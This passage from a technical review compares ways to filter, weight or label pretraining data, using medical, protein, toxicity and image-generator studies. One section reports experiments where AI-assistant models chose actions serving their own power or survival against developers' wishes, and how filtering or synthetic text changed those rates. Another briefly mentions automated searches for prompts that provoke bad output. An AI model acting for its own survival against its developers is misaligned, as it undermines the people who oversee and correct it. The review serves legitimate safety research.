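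Labelling tokens by hand would be slow, so the researchers used a sparse autoencoder. This tool breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each of which another model can describe in words.

1. They selected 600 features with medical descriptions from an autoencoder for Google's Gemma 2 9B.
2. They labelled a token medical if it activated at least two of these features unusually strongly, more than four standard deviations above the mean.
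3. They extended the label to any neighbouring token that activated at least one of the features, and repeated this until no more tokens qualified. The aim was to catch a whole phrase such as "insert the catheter", not just the last word.
4. They trained a small classifier on 8.2 million labelled tokens and ran it over the corpus, since running the autoencoder on everything would have cost too much.

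The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token because it needs that context to distinguish a biological virus from a computer virus.

They then trained models with 521 million parameters at cutoffs that removed between 3% and 50% of all tokens. At the same loss on medical text, token filtering hurt the models' prediction of biology papers less than document filtering did, even though the document classifier had a higher F1 score (0.94, against 0.89 for the token classifier). The two scores measure different tasks, and correctly dropping a document can still remove a lot of harmless text.

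The largest filtered models, with 1.8 billion parameters, scored close to chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered scores on biology and left other subjects unchanged. The token-filtered models often answered common health questions with fluent nonsense, and one answer called bone cysts a type of bacteria. Confident false answers from a consumer assistant could be worse than the knowledge the developer removed, so such a model would also need to learn when to refuse.

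### Larger models show a larger gap

Rathi and Radford measured the effect of filtering by how much computation it would take to train an unfiltered model to predict medical text as well as the filtered one. At 1.8 billion parameters, the unfiltered model would need about a thirtieth of the filtered model's computation to match document filtering. It would need less than a 7,000th to match the more thorough version of token filtering, which replaces medical tokens with a placeholder. Both methods had less effect on smaller models.

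For these models, as is usual, training tokens grow in proportion to parameters, so computation grows with the square of model size. On that basis, the document-filtered model predicts medical text about as well as an unfiltered model with 330 million parameters, and the token-filtered model about as well as one with 20 million. The smallest model in the study had 61 million parameters, so the figure of 7,000 relies on extending a trend beyond the data and is less certain than the figure of 30.

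The same pattern appears in models of proteins. Maiwald and colleagues trained models with between 8 million and 3 billion parameters to predict missing parts of protein sequences, with and without filtering viral proteins out of the training data. They tested how well each model predicted the effects of mutations, using the rank correlation between its predictions and laboratory results. Going from the smallest model to the largest raised the correlation for viral proteins by 0.196 without filtering, but by only 0.071 with it. For other proteins, the correlation rose by 0.232 without filtering and 0.231 with it.

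Widening that filter brought diminishing returns. At 650 million parameters, removing 42 times as many entries made the damage to predictions of viral sequences only 1.6 times as large. Most of the effect on mutation predictions came from a single family, the retroviruses, which the unfiltered models had predicted best. Filtering can't reduce performance much on a family that the unfiltered model already predicts poorly.

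Further training on the removed sequences also restored the lost performance for under $80 of computing, even in the largest model, and public databases hold most of the relevant data. The cost rose with model size, so it could become an obstacle for much larger models. Larger protein models also needed a larger share of their original training tokens to recover, whereas Rathi and Radford found that larger language models needed a smaller share. The difference may come from the training budgets, since every protein model trained on the same number of tokens.

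All of these results come from models far smaller than current commercial ones. Rathi and Radford warn that the trend could reverse if very capable models learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. When they flipped some of the classifier's labels, raising a low error rate even slightly made filtering much less effective. Lowering the cutoff partly compensated, because it removed nearly all the medical text but only some of the other text. It also made the model worse at predicting non-medical text.

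### Unsafe images from safe parts

Even a perfect filter could fail if a model can combine things it saw in training into something it never saw. Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) tested this in *No Safe Dose* with models that generate images from text. They trained the same 1.2-billion-parameter model on versions of a collection of about 8 million images, then gave each trained model 10,000 prompts, 9,000 of which tried to produce unsafe images. A classifier judged the results.

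| Training images | Unsafe outputs |
|---|---|
| Original collection, 1.2% flagged | 20.6% |
| No flagged images | 16.6% |
| No images flagged by any of four classifiers | 13.6% |
| Real web images, none flagged | 23.1% |

Removing every flagged image prevented only about a fifth of the unsafe outputs. Unsafe images that the filter missed probably don't explain the rest. A majority of the other three classifiers flagged only 1.0% of the images that passed the first filter, and filtering with all four classifiers still left 13.6% of outputs unsafe. False alarms on harmless pictures can't explain the remaining unsafe outputs either, because only about 1% of the images produced from ordinary prompts were unsafe, with or without filtering.

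Friedrich and colleagues conclude that the models compose unsafe scenes from individually safe images. A model that has learned people, knives and red liquid separately may be able to draw a stabbing. They inferred this by ruling out other causes and did not trace how a model built a particular image. The models also used a separate, pretrained text encoder to interpret prompts. Replacing it with one trained to avoid unsafe meanings lowered the rate from 16.6% to 9.6%, so part of the remaining ability came from the encoder.

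Models generated more nudity and sexual images as the share of such images in the training data rose, but there was no clear relationship for hateful images or images of self-harm. A model needs examples to learn what a body looks like, but an image is often humiliating because of how it combines ordinary elements. Dangerous science probably includes both knowledge that requires specific examples and knowledge that can be assembled from ordinary facts. From common facts about chemistry, a model can't work out an obscure measurement that appears only in a few removed papers, but it might work out several steps of a procedure.

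The extent of such recombination in language models is unknown. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) lists it as an open question and cites evidence that models can infer general facts from scattered pieces of training text. It interprets existing studies as showing that filtering lasts best when it removes an entire scientific field, and works less well for narrow topics or for tendencies such as toxicity. Removing a whole field eliminates more of the pieces a model could combine, but also more of the knowledge that doctors and researchers need.

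### Text about misbehaving AI

Developers could also filter out stories and research about AI systems that deceive or disobey people, because a model may learn from such text how an AI is expected to behave. *Alignment Pretraining* tested this with 6.9-billion-parameter models and a word list that flagged discussion of AI and hostile portrayals of other intelligent, non-human characters. The filter removed 9.30% of the main training data and 7.88% of the data for a later phase. The researchers repeated other text to replace what was removed.

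The test cast each model as an AI assistant and offered it two actions, one of which served the AI's own power or survival against its developers' wishes. The unfiltered model chose that action 45% of the time and the filtered model 31%. On questions from separate sources, the rates were 40% and 22%. But the word list removed most discussion of AI, favourable or not, so the result doesn't show that the hostile stories caused the difference.

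Adding text worked better than removing it. When synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well made up about 1% of the training data, the rate of misaligned choices fell to 9% on the first set of questions and 6% on the second, with no text removed. Adding the documents and also filtering the corpus gave similar results. The documents used scenarios from the first set, which could have exaggerated the improvement on that set, but they used none from the second. After standard training in helpfulness and safety, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the unfiltered model still chose the misaligned action 34% of the time on the first set, compared with 9% for the model trained on the synthetic documents.

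## Experiments that compare cutoffs, soft weights and labels

A developer who has scored a corpus can use the scores to drop text, weight it or label it. To find out which use is best, an experiment has to change only the use and keep the scores, the pool and the length of training the same. Few experiments do this, and in the broadest one the soft weighting was so weak that it was hardly tested.

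### Five objectives on three tasks

Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.32 billion tokens each. They worked on three kinds of unwanted text, each with its own score:

- **Toxicity.** A classifier called Detoxify estimates the probability that a sentence is toxic. The score is minus that probability.
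- **Personal information.** A detector looks for email addresses, phone numbers and the like, but also for names of people, places and organisations. The score is minus the number found per character.
- **Code style.** A checker counts violations of PEP8, the standard style guide for Python, in each line of code. The score is again minus the number per character.

They compared plain training with five ways of using the score:

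1. Filtering drops every document whose average score falls below a threshold, then repeats the remaining documents until the run reaches 3.32 billion tokens.
2. Conditional training keeps everything and puts a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line, depending on whether its score reaches a threshold. When the model writes, it starts from the "good" marker.
3. Unlikelihood training treats passing sentences normally, but on failing ones it pushes the probability of each token down.
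4. Reward-weighted regression multiplies the loss on each sentence by exp(s/β), so it is exponential reweighting applied to the loss.
5. Advantage-weighted regression does the same after subtracting a running prediction of the score, so a sentence gains weight only by scoring better than expected.

Conditional training is closely related to filtering. If the markers applied to whole documents, the distribution of documents given the "good" marker would, by Bayes' rule, be p(x) · 1[s(x) ≥ t]/α, which is the filtered distribution p_A. A perfect conditional model prompted with "good" would then generate text from the same distribution as a perfect model trained on the filtered corpus. Here the markers apply to sentences, so the match with p_A is only approximate. In practice the conditional model may do better because it can also learn grammar and facts from the documents that a filter would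 discard.

The researchers drew 4,096 samples from each model and scored them with the classifier or checker used in training. The average toxicity score was 0.0141 with plain training and 0.0011 with conditional training. Filtering ranked first or second on every task and beat conditional training on code style. Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression barely improved on plain training.

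They also had another language model search for prompts that provoke bad output, over ten rounds. Models trained with conditional training or filtering resisted these prompts well on all three tasks. Unlikelihood training was the most robust method on toxicity and the least robust on personal information. With every method, the search kept finding prompts that provoked worse output from round to round.

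Labels worked better the earlier in training they started. For personal information, the average score for unwanted output was 0.0013 with labels throughout training, 0.0018 with labels only in the second half, and 0.0023 with labels only in the last tenth.

To assess general ability, Korbak and colleagues measured each model's KL divergence from GPT-3, or from OpenAI's Codex for code. Filtering produced the largest divergence of any method on the personal-information and code-style tasks. But this measure averages over text that GPT-3 writes, and much ordinary text contains the names that the detector flags, so a model that avoids names will score badly even if it has lost no skill. Filtering did much less damage on other tests. On HumanEval, a set of programming problems, it was the only method that matched plain training when the model had 100 attempts at each problem. On GLUE, a set of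 language-understanding tasks, the filtered models came within about a point of those given plain training.

### How weak the soft weights were

Reward-weighted regression may have performed poorly because of the settings listed in the paper rather than because it uses exponential weights, though the researchers didn't test this.

For toxicity, the score runs from −1 to 0 and β was 1, so the weights range from 0.37 for the most toxic sentence possible to 1 for the cleanest. Whatever the corpus, weights that differ by at most a factor of e can't reduce the effective sample size below 79% or move the distribution by more than 0.12 nats, the same divergence as a cutoff that drops 12% of the text. On a mostly clean corpus, the change is far smaller. If 2% of sentences had a toxicity of 0.9 and the rest 0.01, the weights would reduce the toxic share to 0.8%, with a divergence of 0.004 nats.

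The other methods were very strict by comparison. Conditional training used a threshold of 0.00056 and filtering one of 0.00078, presumably both toxicity probabilities.

| Toxicity of a sentence | Marker in conditional training | Weight in reward-weighted regression |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | good | 0.9999 |
| 0.001 | bad | 0.999 |
| 0.1 | bad | 0.90 |
| 0.9 | bad | 0.41 |

Reward-weighted regression used a β of 10 on the personal information and code style tasks, which made it almost identical to plain training. For example, a 100-character sentence with two phone numbers scores −0.02, so its weight is exp(−0.002), or 0.998. Conditional training would mark the same sentence "bad". The researchers chose β by comparing results, so stronger weighting may have done worse, but the published comparison covers only weak weighting.

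If the weights hardly differed, they can't easily explain why the method made the model worse on toxicity, but batch size can. A batch is the set of texts a model processes before each update of its parameters. For the same number of tokens, a batch 16 times as large means a sixteenth as many updates.

| Objective | Batch size, toxicity | GLUE, toxicity | Batch size, personal information | GLUE, personal information |
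|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain training | 64 | 72.1 | 64 | 72.1 |
| Conditional training | 64 | 71.4 | 64 | 72.5 |
| Filtering | 64 | 71.0 | 64 | 71.4 |
| Unlikelihood | 64 | 68.8 | 64 | 72.9 |
| Advantage-weighted | 1,024 | 66.0 | 64 | 72.7 |
| Reward-weighted | 1,024 | 58.2 | 64 | 70.1 |

The two weighted methods did worst on GLUE only where they used the large batch, with one exception. Reward-weighted regression also did worst on personal information, but by a margin no larger than the spread between repeated fine-tuning runs. The researchers tuned batch size separately for each objective by its training loss, so the objectives can differ in batch size as well as in their weights.

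The comparison was also unfair to filtering because filtering judged whole documents, while the other methods worked on sentences or lines. A document with 50 clean sentences and one scoring 0.9 has an average toxicity of about 0.018, more than 20 times the threshold, so the filter discards all 51 sentences. Conditional training marks only the toxic sentence "bad" and keeps the others as good examples. Because filtering leaves less data, training has to repeat the remaining documents. The model might have lost less ability with a sentence-level filter or a larger pool of documents to filter.

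The result for conditional training mostly holds despite these problems, because conditional training used the same batch size as plain training and produced far cleaner output. But because of the same problems, there is almost no evidence about exponential weights.

### Toxicity labels on larger models

*Adding Instructions during Pretraining* compares filtering with labelling on models with 357 million and 1.3 billion parameters. Both methods used Perspective toxicity scores for 2,000-token pieces of text. The filter replaced the 4.1% of pieces that scored 0.5 or more with non-toxic ones, so the amount of training text stayed the same. The labelled corpus kept every piece. Most pieces that scored below 0.1 got a short preface such as "This is a non-toxic post", and most that scored 0.5 or more got one calling them toxic. About 65% of the corpus had no label.

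The filter reduced the chance of at least one toxic result among 25 continuations by 17% compared with plain training. Labels reduced it by 61% when the prompt began with the non-toxic preface. Without the preface, labels reduced it by only about 7%, less than the filter did. With 8.3 billion parameters, the reductions were 20% for the filter and 70% for labels with the preface.

Strictness probably explains much of the difference. The "non-toxic" label covers text scoring below 0.1, which is 35% of the corpus, while the filter kept the 96% that scored below 0.5. Asking an ideal model for "non-toxic" text moves it a KL divergence of 1.06 nats from the original distribution, while the filter moves it 0.04. A fair comparison would use a filter with a cutoff of 0.1. In the 2021 sweep by Welbl and colleagues, that cutoff reduced the chance of toxic output from 44% to 20%, a fall of 55%. This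 is close to 61%, but the models and corpora differ, so the similarity is only suggestive.

The form of the label also affected toxicity. In the smallest configuration, a label with one of two numbers, 0.1 or 0.5, reduced the chance of toxic output by 36%, while a label with the text's score to two decimal places reduced it by only 7%. The more detailed label contains more information, but each value appears less often in training.

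The models' ability to detect offensive text from a few examples rose by 2.5% with the filter and 1.3% with labels. A separate filter that removed whole documents without replacing them lowered this ability by 8%, although it removed only 2.5% of the documents. It also reduced the chance of toxic output by only 4.6%, compared with 16% for the filter on pieces in the same configuration. Filtering seems to work better when it scores and removes the same units that the model trains on, which again suggests that Korbak and colleagues' document filter was a weak form of the method.

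*Introspective X Training* (2026) tests whether it helps to drop the low tiers once every piece of text has a quality marker. It compares models trained on the top one, two or three tiers. Including lower tiers improved performance at every compute budget, and by more at larger budgets. Because all the models were trained with markers, the experiment measures what low-quality text adds when it is labelled, but doesn't compare labelling with an ordinary filter on unlabelled text. The narrower selections also run out of fresh text sooner, so repetition might account for part of the widening gap.

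### Top-ranked text against sampled text

QuRating is the best-known test of exponential weights on text. Wettig and colleagues had GPT-3.5 compare 250,000 pairs of passages on each of four criteria, then used its choices to train a model that rates text. They trained language models on the two kinds of 30-billion-token selection described earlier, the highest-rated documents and a random sample weighted by exp(s/τ). Each language model had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on its selection once.

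They describe their sampling as an implicit form of reward-weighted regression, because drawing a document more often has, on average, much the same effect as giving its loss more weight. They add that, for large samples, the method approximates pretraining on random text and then using reinforcement learning to steer the model towards highly rated documents, with τ setting the strength of the penalty on KL divergence from the pretrained model.

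Their setting of τ = 2 is mild, but it still makes the weights depend more strongly on ratings than Korbak and colleagues did. Ratings had a variance of 1, so a document two standard deviations above the average gets e² (about 7.4) times the weight of a document two standard deviations below it.

| Selection | Perplexity on held-out text | Average accuracy on ten tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 8.96 | 44.9% |
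| Writing style, highest-rated | 10.53 | 43.4% |
| Writing style, τ = 2 | 8.90 | 45.0% |
| Facts and trivia, highest-rated | 10.56 | 45.8% |
| Facts and trivia, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.2% |
| Educational value, highest-rated | 10.59 | 46.7% |
| Educational value, τ = 2 | 8.91 | 46.7% |
| Required expertise, highest-rated | 11.54 | 43.9% |
| Required expertise, τ = 2 | 8.93 | 46.0% |
| Random, 50% more text | 8.46 | 46.8% |

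Sampling gave lower perplexity than taking the highest-rated documents for all four criteria, and at least equal accuracy. For educational value, the criterion that worked best, the two methods had the same average accuracy. Taking the highest-rated documents did better on reading comprehension (54.7% against 53.3%), while sampling did better on common sense (56.3% against 54.9%) and recall of facts (15.7% against 14.4%). Sampling beat random selection on all ten tasks, but taking the highest-rated documents always did worse than random selection on at least one.

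Sampling also skewed topics less than taking the top-scoring pages did. The researchers applied both methods to the personal and company websites that Lucy and colleagues had collected, keeping 10% with each. Sampling by educational value kept 16% of the pages about research and universities and 6% of those about fashion. Taking the top tenth made these differences much larger for topics, occupations and regions.

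These results can't isolate the effect of a soft boundary, because the two selections differ too much in strength. A cutoff as mild as the sample would keep the top 90% of the pool and draw 30 billion tokens at random from that 90%. The published comparison doesn't include that cutoff, so the results may show only that a mild selection is safer than an extreme one when the rating is a poor guide. The pattern fits that explanation well, since sampling helped most for writing style and required expertise, where the strict selection did worse than random text.

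In Olmo 3, Ettinger and colleagues sorted web text into 20 quality buckets and compared flat cutoffs with a schedule that repeats better buckets more often. To imitate a full-length run, they repeated the text in each cutoff experiment as often as such a run would require, about 1.1 times for the top 50% and 1.8 times for the top 30%. They report that the graded schedule beat the flat cutoffs at every level of repetition. Both methods used the same buckets and the same kind of text, so this comparison transfers more directly to web filtering than the others here. But it doesn't equalise the KL divergence or the effective sample size, so the schedule may have done better partly because it favoured high scores more strongly or kept more of the pool.

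Reflection adopted the same framework for Beam and used an exponential schedule in its tests of classifiers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* also describes a test of flat cutoffs, in which the best cutoff kept the top three of 20 tiers (about 15% of the tokens) in the smallest models and the top six (about 30%) in the largest. A comparison at a single scale can therefore mislead. A graded schedule tested against a fixed 15% cutoff would gain an advantage in the larger models just because that cutoff had become too strict.

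### Soft weights with a different score or purpose

He, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *SoftDedup*, weighted documents instead of removing near-copies. They used a model that predicts each token from the previous three to estimate how common each document's wording was, then sampled the text with the most common wording about a tenth as often as the text with the rarest. Models with 1.3 billion parameters trained on 40 billion tokens averaged 38.6% on twelve tasks with these weights, 37.4% after standard removal of near-copies and 36.8% with neither.

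The weights are based on common wording, whereas the removal is based on overlap between pairs of documents. The weights also helped on corpora from which near-copies had already been removed, where models reached the same perplexity in 26–39% fewer steps. The measure of common wording therefore seems useful, but He and colleagues don't show that a cutoff on it would work worse.

Hao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *BLISS*, report that softmax weights, which are exponential weights scaled to sum to 1, averaged 44.7% on nine tasks, compared with 43.6% for raw scores. With these scores, softmax favors important documents less than raw weighting does, although the paper suggests that the exponential amplifies them. The scores lie between 0 and 1, so exponential weights differ by at most a factor of e, while raw scores can differ by any factor. A document scoring 0.9 gets nine times the weight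 of one scoring 0.1 under raw weighting, but only 2.2 times under softmax.

If the gain is real, it is therefore evidence for gentler weights. More than half of it comes from one task, BoolQ, and the standard error of each average is about 1.3 points. The weights also affect the final model only indirectly. Hao and colleagues use them to train a small stand-in model and a scorer, then keep the top 20% of documents by score, so every language model in the comparison trained on text chosen by a hard cutoff.

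### Robots and scarce speech recordings

The cleanest design so far comes from robotics. *What Matters in Quality-Aware VLA Pretraining* compares all three uses of a score on three models that turn camera images and instructions into movements. The training data were 5,000 simulated tasks carried out by people, who sometimes hesitated or took detours. Scores measured progress towards the goal, either over ten video frames or over a whole demonstration. For short stretches, the three methods worked as follows:

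- **Weights:** min(exp(10Δ), 2), where Δ is the change in progress. The cap applies once Δ reaches 0.07, so the weights mainly reduce the influence of poor stretches.
- **Filter:** keep the best half of the data and repeat it to match the number of updates.
- **Labels:** a quality tag from 1 to 5, with tag 5 on every example in later fine-tuning and in use.

No method was best for all three models. One model did about equally well with labels and weights and worse with the filter. Another did best with labels. The third did better with the filter than with labels under all four ways of computing the score. Labeling whole demonstrations with a score that gives credit for approaching an object raised average success in all three models: from 57.4% to 58.0%, from 5.1% to 8.8%, and from 25.8% to 27.8%.

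Even these gains became uncertain when the training was repeated with other random seeds. Across nine pairs of runs, training with labels did better than plain training in six, equally well in one and worse in two. For the model with the largest gain, the average improvement was 23% of plain training's success rate, with a standard deviation of 45%. The first run alone had shown a 74% improvement. Most of the text experiments above report one pretraining run per setting.

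*QuaSR* (2026) compares weights with cutoffs for speech recognition in two Pacific languages, using 3.6 hours of recordings for one and one hour for the other. Giving the hardest recordings less weight led to fewer errors than removing the worst 10% or 20%. With so little data, almost any recording contains sounds or words that the others lack. The result may carry over to languages with very little text, but an English web corpus has plenty of substitutes for each page a filter removes.

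The robot rankings transfer less well to web text, because a hesitant movement is just a worse way of doing the task, while a badly written web page may contain a fact that no other page has. The study's checks are still applicable to text. It matched the data and updates for each method, compared its filter with a random half, and repeated key results with different seeds.

### A comparison that would settle more

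A fair test on text would start with one pool and one score, computed for the same units under every method. It would then match the strength of the cutoff and the weights. Using percentile ranks as the scores makes this easy. For a strict cutoff that keeps a share α, and exponential weights on ranks with a small β, the quantities are:

| | Cutoff | Exponential weights |
|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 1 − α/2 | 1 − β |
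| Effective sample size, share of pool | α | 2β |
| KL divergence from the pool, nats | log(1/α) | log(1/β) − 1 |

Setting β = α/2 matches both the average rank and the effective sample size. The weights then diverge from the pool by 0.31 nats less than the cutoff, whatever the value of α. Setting β = α/e matches the KL divergence instead, but gives the weights a higher average rank and a smaller effective sample size. For a cutoff at the top 10%, the first choice is the earlier example with β = 0.05, and the second gives β = 0.037:

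| | Cutoff | β = 0.05 | β = 0.037 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average rank | 0.950 | 0.950 | 0.963 |
| Effective sample size | 10% | 10% | 7.4% |
| KL divergence, nats | 2.30 | 2.00 | 2.30 |
| Share drawn from below the cutoff | 0% | 13.5% | 6.6% |

The version with β = 0.05 isolates the soft boundary best. If it produced a better model than the cutoff, the likely reasons would be that it includes text from below the cutoff or gives extra weight to the top-ranked pages. Testing a ramp, or a cutoff with graded weights above it, would help separate these two explanations. Training on a tenth as many tokens as the pool holds would limit repetition. The cutoff run would then make one pass over its text, and the top-ranked pages would appear about twice under β = 0.05 and 2.7 times under β = 0.037.

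When labels are compared with a cutoff, the "good" marker should cover the same top 10% of the data that the cutoff keeps. An ideal model prompted with that marker has the same distribution as an ideal model trained on the filtered data, so the two methods select equally strongly. Also testing the labelled model without the marker would show how much of its advantage depends on the prompt.

The comparison needs several model sizes and run lengths. Mohri and colleagues found that unfiltered text overtook filtered text only when both the model and the number of training steps were large enough, and a similar reversal could happen between cutoffs and weights. At each scale, experimenters should try several values of α with their matching values of β, because which method does better can depend on the strictness. They should also run each setting with more than one random seed and test the models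 on text unlike the classifier's reference set.

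## Cutoffs that developers chose and revised

Developers of deployed models rarely run comparisons like that at full size, because they would have to train a separate model for each cutoff. But some have published the cutoff they used, and a few have explained why they changed it. These accounts are good evidence of what a filter does to a real dataset, because developers can count what the filter removed. They are weaker evidence of its effect on the model, because new versions usually differ in several other ways too. The two most informative cases come from models that generate images from text.

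### Women in DALL·E 2's training data

OpenAI trained DALL·E 2, an image generator released in 2022, on hundreds of millions of captioned images. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the company first removed violent and sexual images from this data. Staff defined each category, collected a few hundred positive and negative examples, and trained classifiers on them. To improve the classifiers, people then labelled more images, including many that an early version had wrongly flagged and others that resembled examples it had missed.

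OpenAI set the thresholds to catch nearly all the bad images, even if that meant removing many acceptable ones. It reasoned that making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it something later. The filters removed about 5% of the dataset, and most of the removed images didn't violate the company's content policy. OpenAI doesn't give the threshold values.

To test the filters, OpenAI trained two versions of GLIDE, an earlier image generator, one on the filtered data and one on the unfiltered data, with otherwise identical settings. The filtered version generally produced less explicit or graphic content when prompted for it, but it also produced fewer images of women. For the prompt "a ceo", the unfiltered version showed more men than women, while the filtered version showed almost only men. Since only the data differed, the filters probably caused these changes.

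OpenAI then counted words in the captions before and after filtering. The frequency of "woman" fell by 14% and that of "man" by 6%, so the ratio of "woman" to "man" fell by about 9%. To explain the difference, OpenAI suggests that the original dataset may show women in sexualised contexts more often and that the classifiers may be biased. A 9% shift seems too small to turn a mostly male set of chief executives into an almost entirely male one. The filters may have removed a larger share of women among pictures of executives, or the model may have exaggerated the imbalance in its training data.

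### Reweighting what is left

OpenAI kept the strict filters and gave more weight to the kinds of images that the filters had made less common. This technique, called importance weighting, is a standard way to use a sample from one distribution in place of a sample from another. Each item's weight is its probability under the desired distribution divided by its probability under the distribution the sample came from.

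Applied to individual images, this correction does nothing, because a cutoff raises the probability of every surviving image by the same factor and the weights would all be equal. The removed images have no copies left to weight. The correction therefore has to work on broader kinds of image. If P(A | k) is the pass rate for kind k, the topic-share formula gives the weight that restores its original share:

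w(k) = P(k) / P(k | A) = α / P(A | k).

OpenAI illustrates this with a dataset that is half cats and half dogs, from which a filter removes 50% of the cats and 75% of the dogs. The filter keeps 37.5% of the images overall, so each remaining cat gets a weight of 0.75 and each remaining dog a weight of 1.5. A dog picture then counts twice as much as a cat picture, which restores the even split. The unequal weights reduce the effective sample size to 89% of the number of remaining images.

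Real images aren't sorted into kinds, so OpenAI trained another classifier to predict whether an image came from the filtered or the unfiltered dataset, with equal numbers from each. If the classifier gives a probability u that the image is from the unfiltered dataset, the weight is u/(1 − u), so a probability of 0.8 gives a weight of 4. With 95% of the dataset kept, a weight of 4 implies that only about 24% of similar images passed the filters. The weight is the exponential of the classifier's log-odds, so this reweighting is an exponential tilt with β = 1, applied after a hard cutoff.

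This classifier must not be too accurate, because a perfect one would reproduce the original filters' decisions and give every surviving image the same weight. OpenAI therefore used a simple linear classifier on top of a small CLIP model, which could recognise broad categories but not the exact boundary of the filters.

With the weights applied, the frequencies of "man" and "woman" were each within about 1% of their original values. After OpenAI fine-tuned the filtered GLIDE model with the weights, the model's output for the prompts that had shown bias was much closer to the unfiltered model's.

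The weights restore how often women appear, but not the variety of those pictures. If the filters had removed nearly all pictures of women swimming, for example, the model would see portraits of women more often but still learn little about female swimmers. The largest weights also go to the images most like the removed ones, including any explicit images that the filters missed, so reweighting may have undone some of the filters' benefit. OpenAI gives no figure for explicit output after reweighting.

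The same formula works for text. Each entertainment token left after FineWeb-Edu's filter would need a weight of 5 to restore the topic's share. Training on the same tokens about five times is a poor substitute for training on different ones.

For the next version, DALL·E 3, OpenAI relaxed the broad filters for sexual and violent images and added narrower ones for categories such as graphic sexualisation and hateful imagery, according to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023). The card reports that this enlarged the training set and reduced the model's bias against generating women, but gives no numbers for either. In an early trial, the people in the images were mostly white, young and female. The looser filters may not be the cause, since OpenAI had also changed the training data and connected the model to ChatGPT, which rewrites users' prompts.

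The early version could still generate sexual images. OpenAI addressed this partly after training, by refusing some prompts, checking finished images and steering the model away from unwanted ones. On prompts designed to provoke unintended sexual images, the rate of such images fell to 0.7% at launch.

### Stable Diffusion's cutoff goes from 0.1 to 0.98

Stability AI publishes the weights of its Stable Diffusion image generators, so users can switch off any filter on the output. It drew its training images from LAION-5B, a public collection of web images with captions. Each image has a score called punsafe, a classifier's estimate of the probability that the image is unsafe. Beaumont (2022) reports in *LAION-5B* that 2.9% of the images with English captions score above 0.5.

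The first versions of Stable Diffusion used little filtering. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* reports that version 2.0, released in November 2022, used a punsafe cutoff of 0.1, which the card describes as conservative, and a minimum score for visual appeal. Some users protested that the new model couldn't produce nudity. Emad Mostaque, who then ran the company, replied that no critic had explained why a model should include both sexual content and images of children, according to The Decoder.

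A few weeks later, the company released version 2.1 with a looser filter. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) explains that the old filter had "dramatically cut down on the number of people in the dataset", which made people harder to generate, although images of buildings, interiors, wildlife and landscapes had improved. A classifier that looks for nudity probably scores ordinary pictures of people higher than pictures of buildings, so a very strict cutoff would remove a larger share of the pictures of people.

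The new cutoff was 0.98, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v2-1-base Model Card*. This let in images with scores between 0.1 and 0.98, including some that the classifier rated as almost certainly unsafe. If the scores were true probabilities, the old cutoff of 0.1 would imply that keeping an unsafe image was nine times as bad as losing a harmless one, and the new cutoff would imply that losing the harmless image was 49 times as bad as keeping the unsafe one. Stability AI is unlikely to have changed its priorities that much in a few weeks. More probably, the scores weren't accurate probabilities, and many harmless pictures of people scored well above 0.1.

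Stability AI says the new filter still removed adult content and had fewer false positives, but it doesn't give the share of images removed at either cutoff. As a rough indication, *Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) found that over 90% of the images in LAION-Pop, a curated subset of LAION-5B, scored below 0.2. The share could be quite different in the full collection, and lower for pictures of people.

### What changed in the images and in their use

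Brack, Friedrich and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation*, tested several versions on more than 4,700 prompts from real users. These prompts are unusually likely to lead to inappropriate images, even when they don't ask for them. Each model generated ten images per prompt, and two classifiers judged the results:

| Version | punsafe cutoff | Inappropriate images, sexual prompts | Inappropriate images, all prompts |
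|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | None | 29% | 38% |
| 2.0 | 0.1 | 23% | 36% |
| 2.1 | 0.98 | 22% | 35% |

The strict cutoff coincided with a modest fall, and loosening it didn't bring a rise. But version 2.0 also had a new text encoder, the component that interprets the prompt. Brack and colleagues also tested MultiFusion, which combines the image generator from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with a different text encoder. It produced inappropriate images for 22% of the sexual prompts, compared with 29% for Stable Diffusion 1.4. The new encoder could therefore account for the whole fall in version 2.0.

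The lack of a rise in version 2.1 is also weak evidence that the looser cutoff was harmless. The base version of 2.1 started from a model trained for 1.4 million steps at the old cutoff and trained for another 220,000 at the new one, so only about 14% of its training used the looser filter. Stability AI also lists more data among the changes. One of the two classifiers flags some harmless images, which makes real differences harder to see. *Image-Perfect Imperfections* (2024) found that, on prompts with explicit sexual words, version 2.1 still generated some explicit images but fewer than 1.5, and attributed the decrease to the filtered data.

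The controlled experiment by Friedrich and colleagues gives a better idea of how much a cutoff could matter. As the share of unsafe training images rose from 0% to 5%, the share of unsafe outputs rose from 16.6% to 25.5%. Almost doubling the share of unsafe training images to 9.6% added only 0.9 percentage points. The same 96,000 unsafe images had a larger effect in a dataset of one million (26.2% unsafe outputs) than in one of eight million (20.6%), so their share mattered more than their number. Removing the unsafe images had no measurable effect on general image quality, but they were rare in the full dataset, and the tests didn't separately measure the quality of pictures of people, where Stability AI's users noticed a problem.

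Usage changed far more than the test results. In *Video Deepfake Abuse*, Kamachee, Casper and colleagues (2025) counted the modified versions of Stable Diffusion tagged as not safe for work on Civitai, a site where users share such models. They found 37,075 for the 1.x models, 186 for 2.x and 19,015 for SDXL, a later model. They interpret this as evidence that filtering reduces such use, but note that other changes may have contributed.

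The figures also show that people mostly stopped using 2.x for anything. The ratio of these modified models to all others was 0.49 for 1.x and 0.20 for 2.x, which implies about 76,000 other models for 1.x and 930 for 2.x, so ordinary use also fell by about 99%. The ratio fell by about 60%, which is a fairer measure of how the mix of uses changed. The filter could still have caused much of the overall decline, since some users wrote that people had abandoned version 2.0 because it couldn't generate sexual images. The counts combine 2.0 and 2.1, so they can't show the effect of loosening the cutoff.

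### What language model developers disclose

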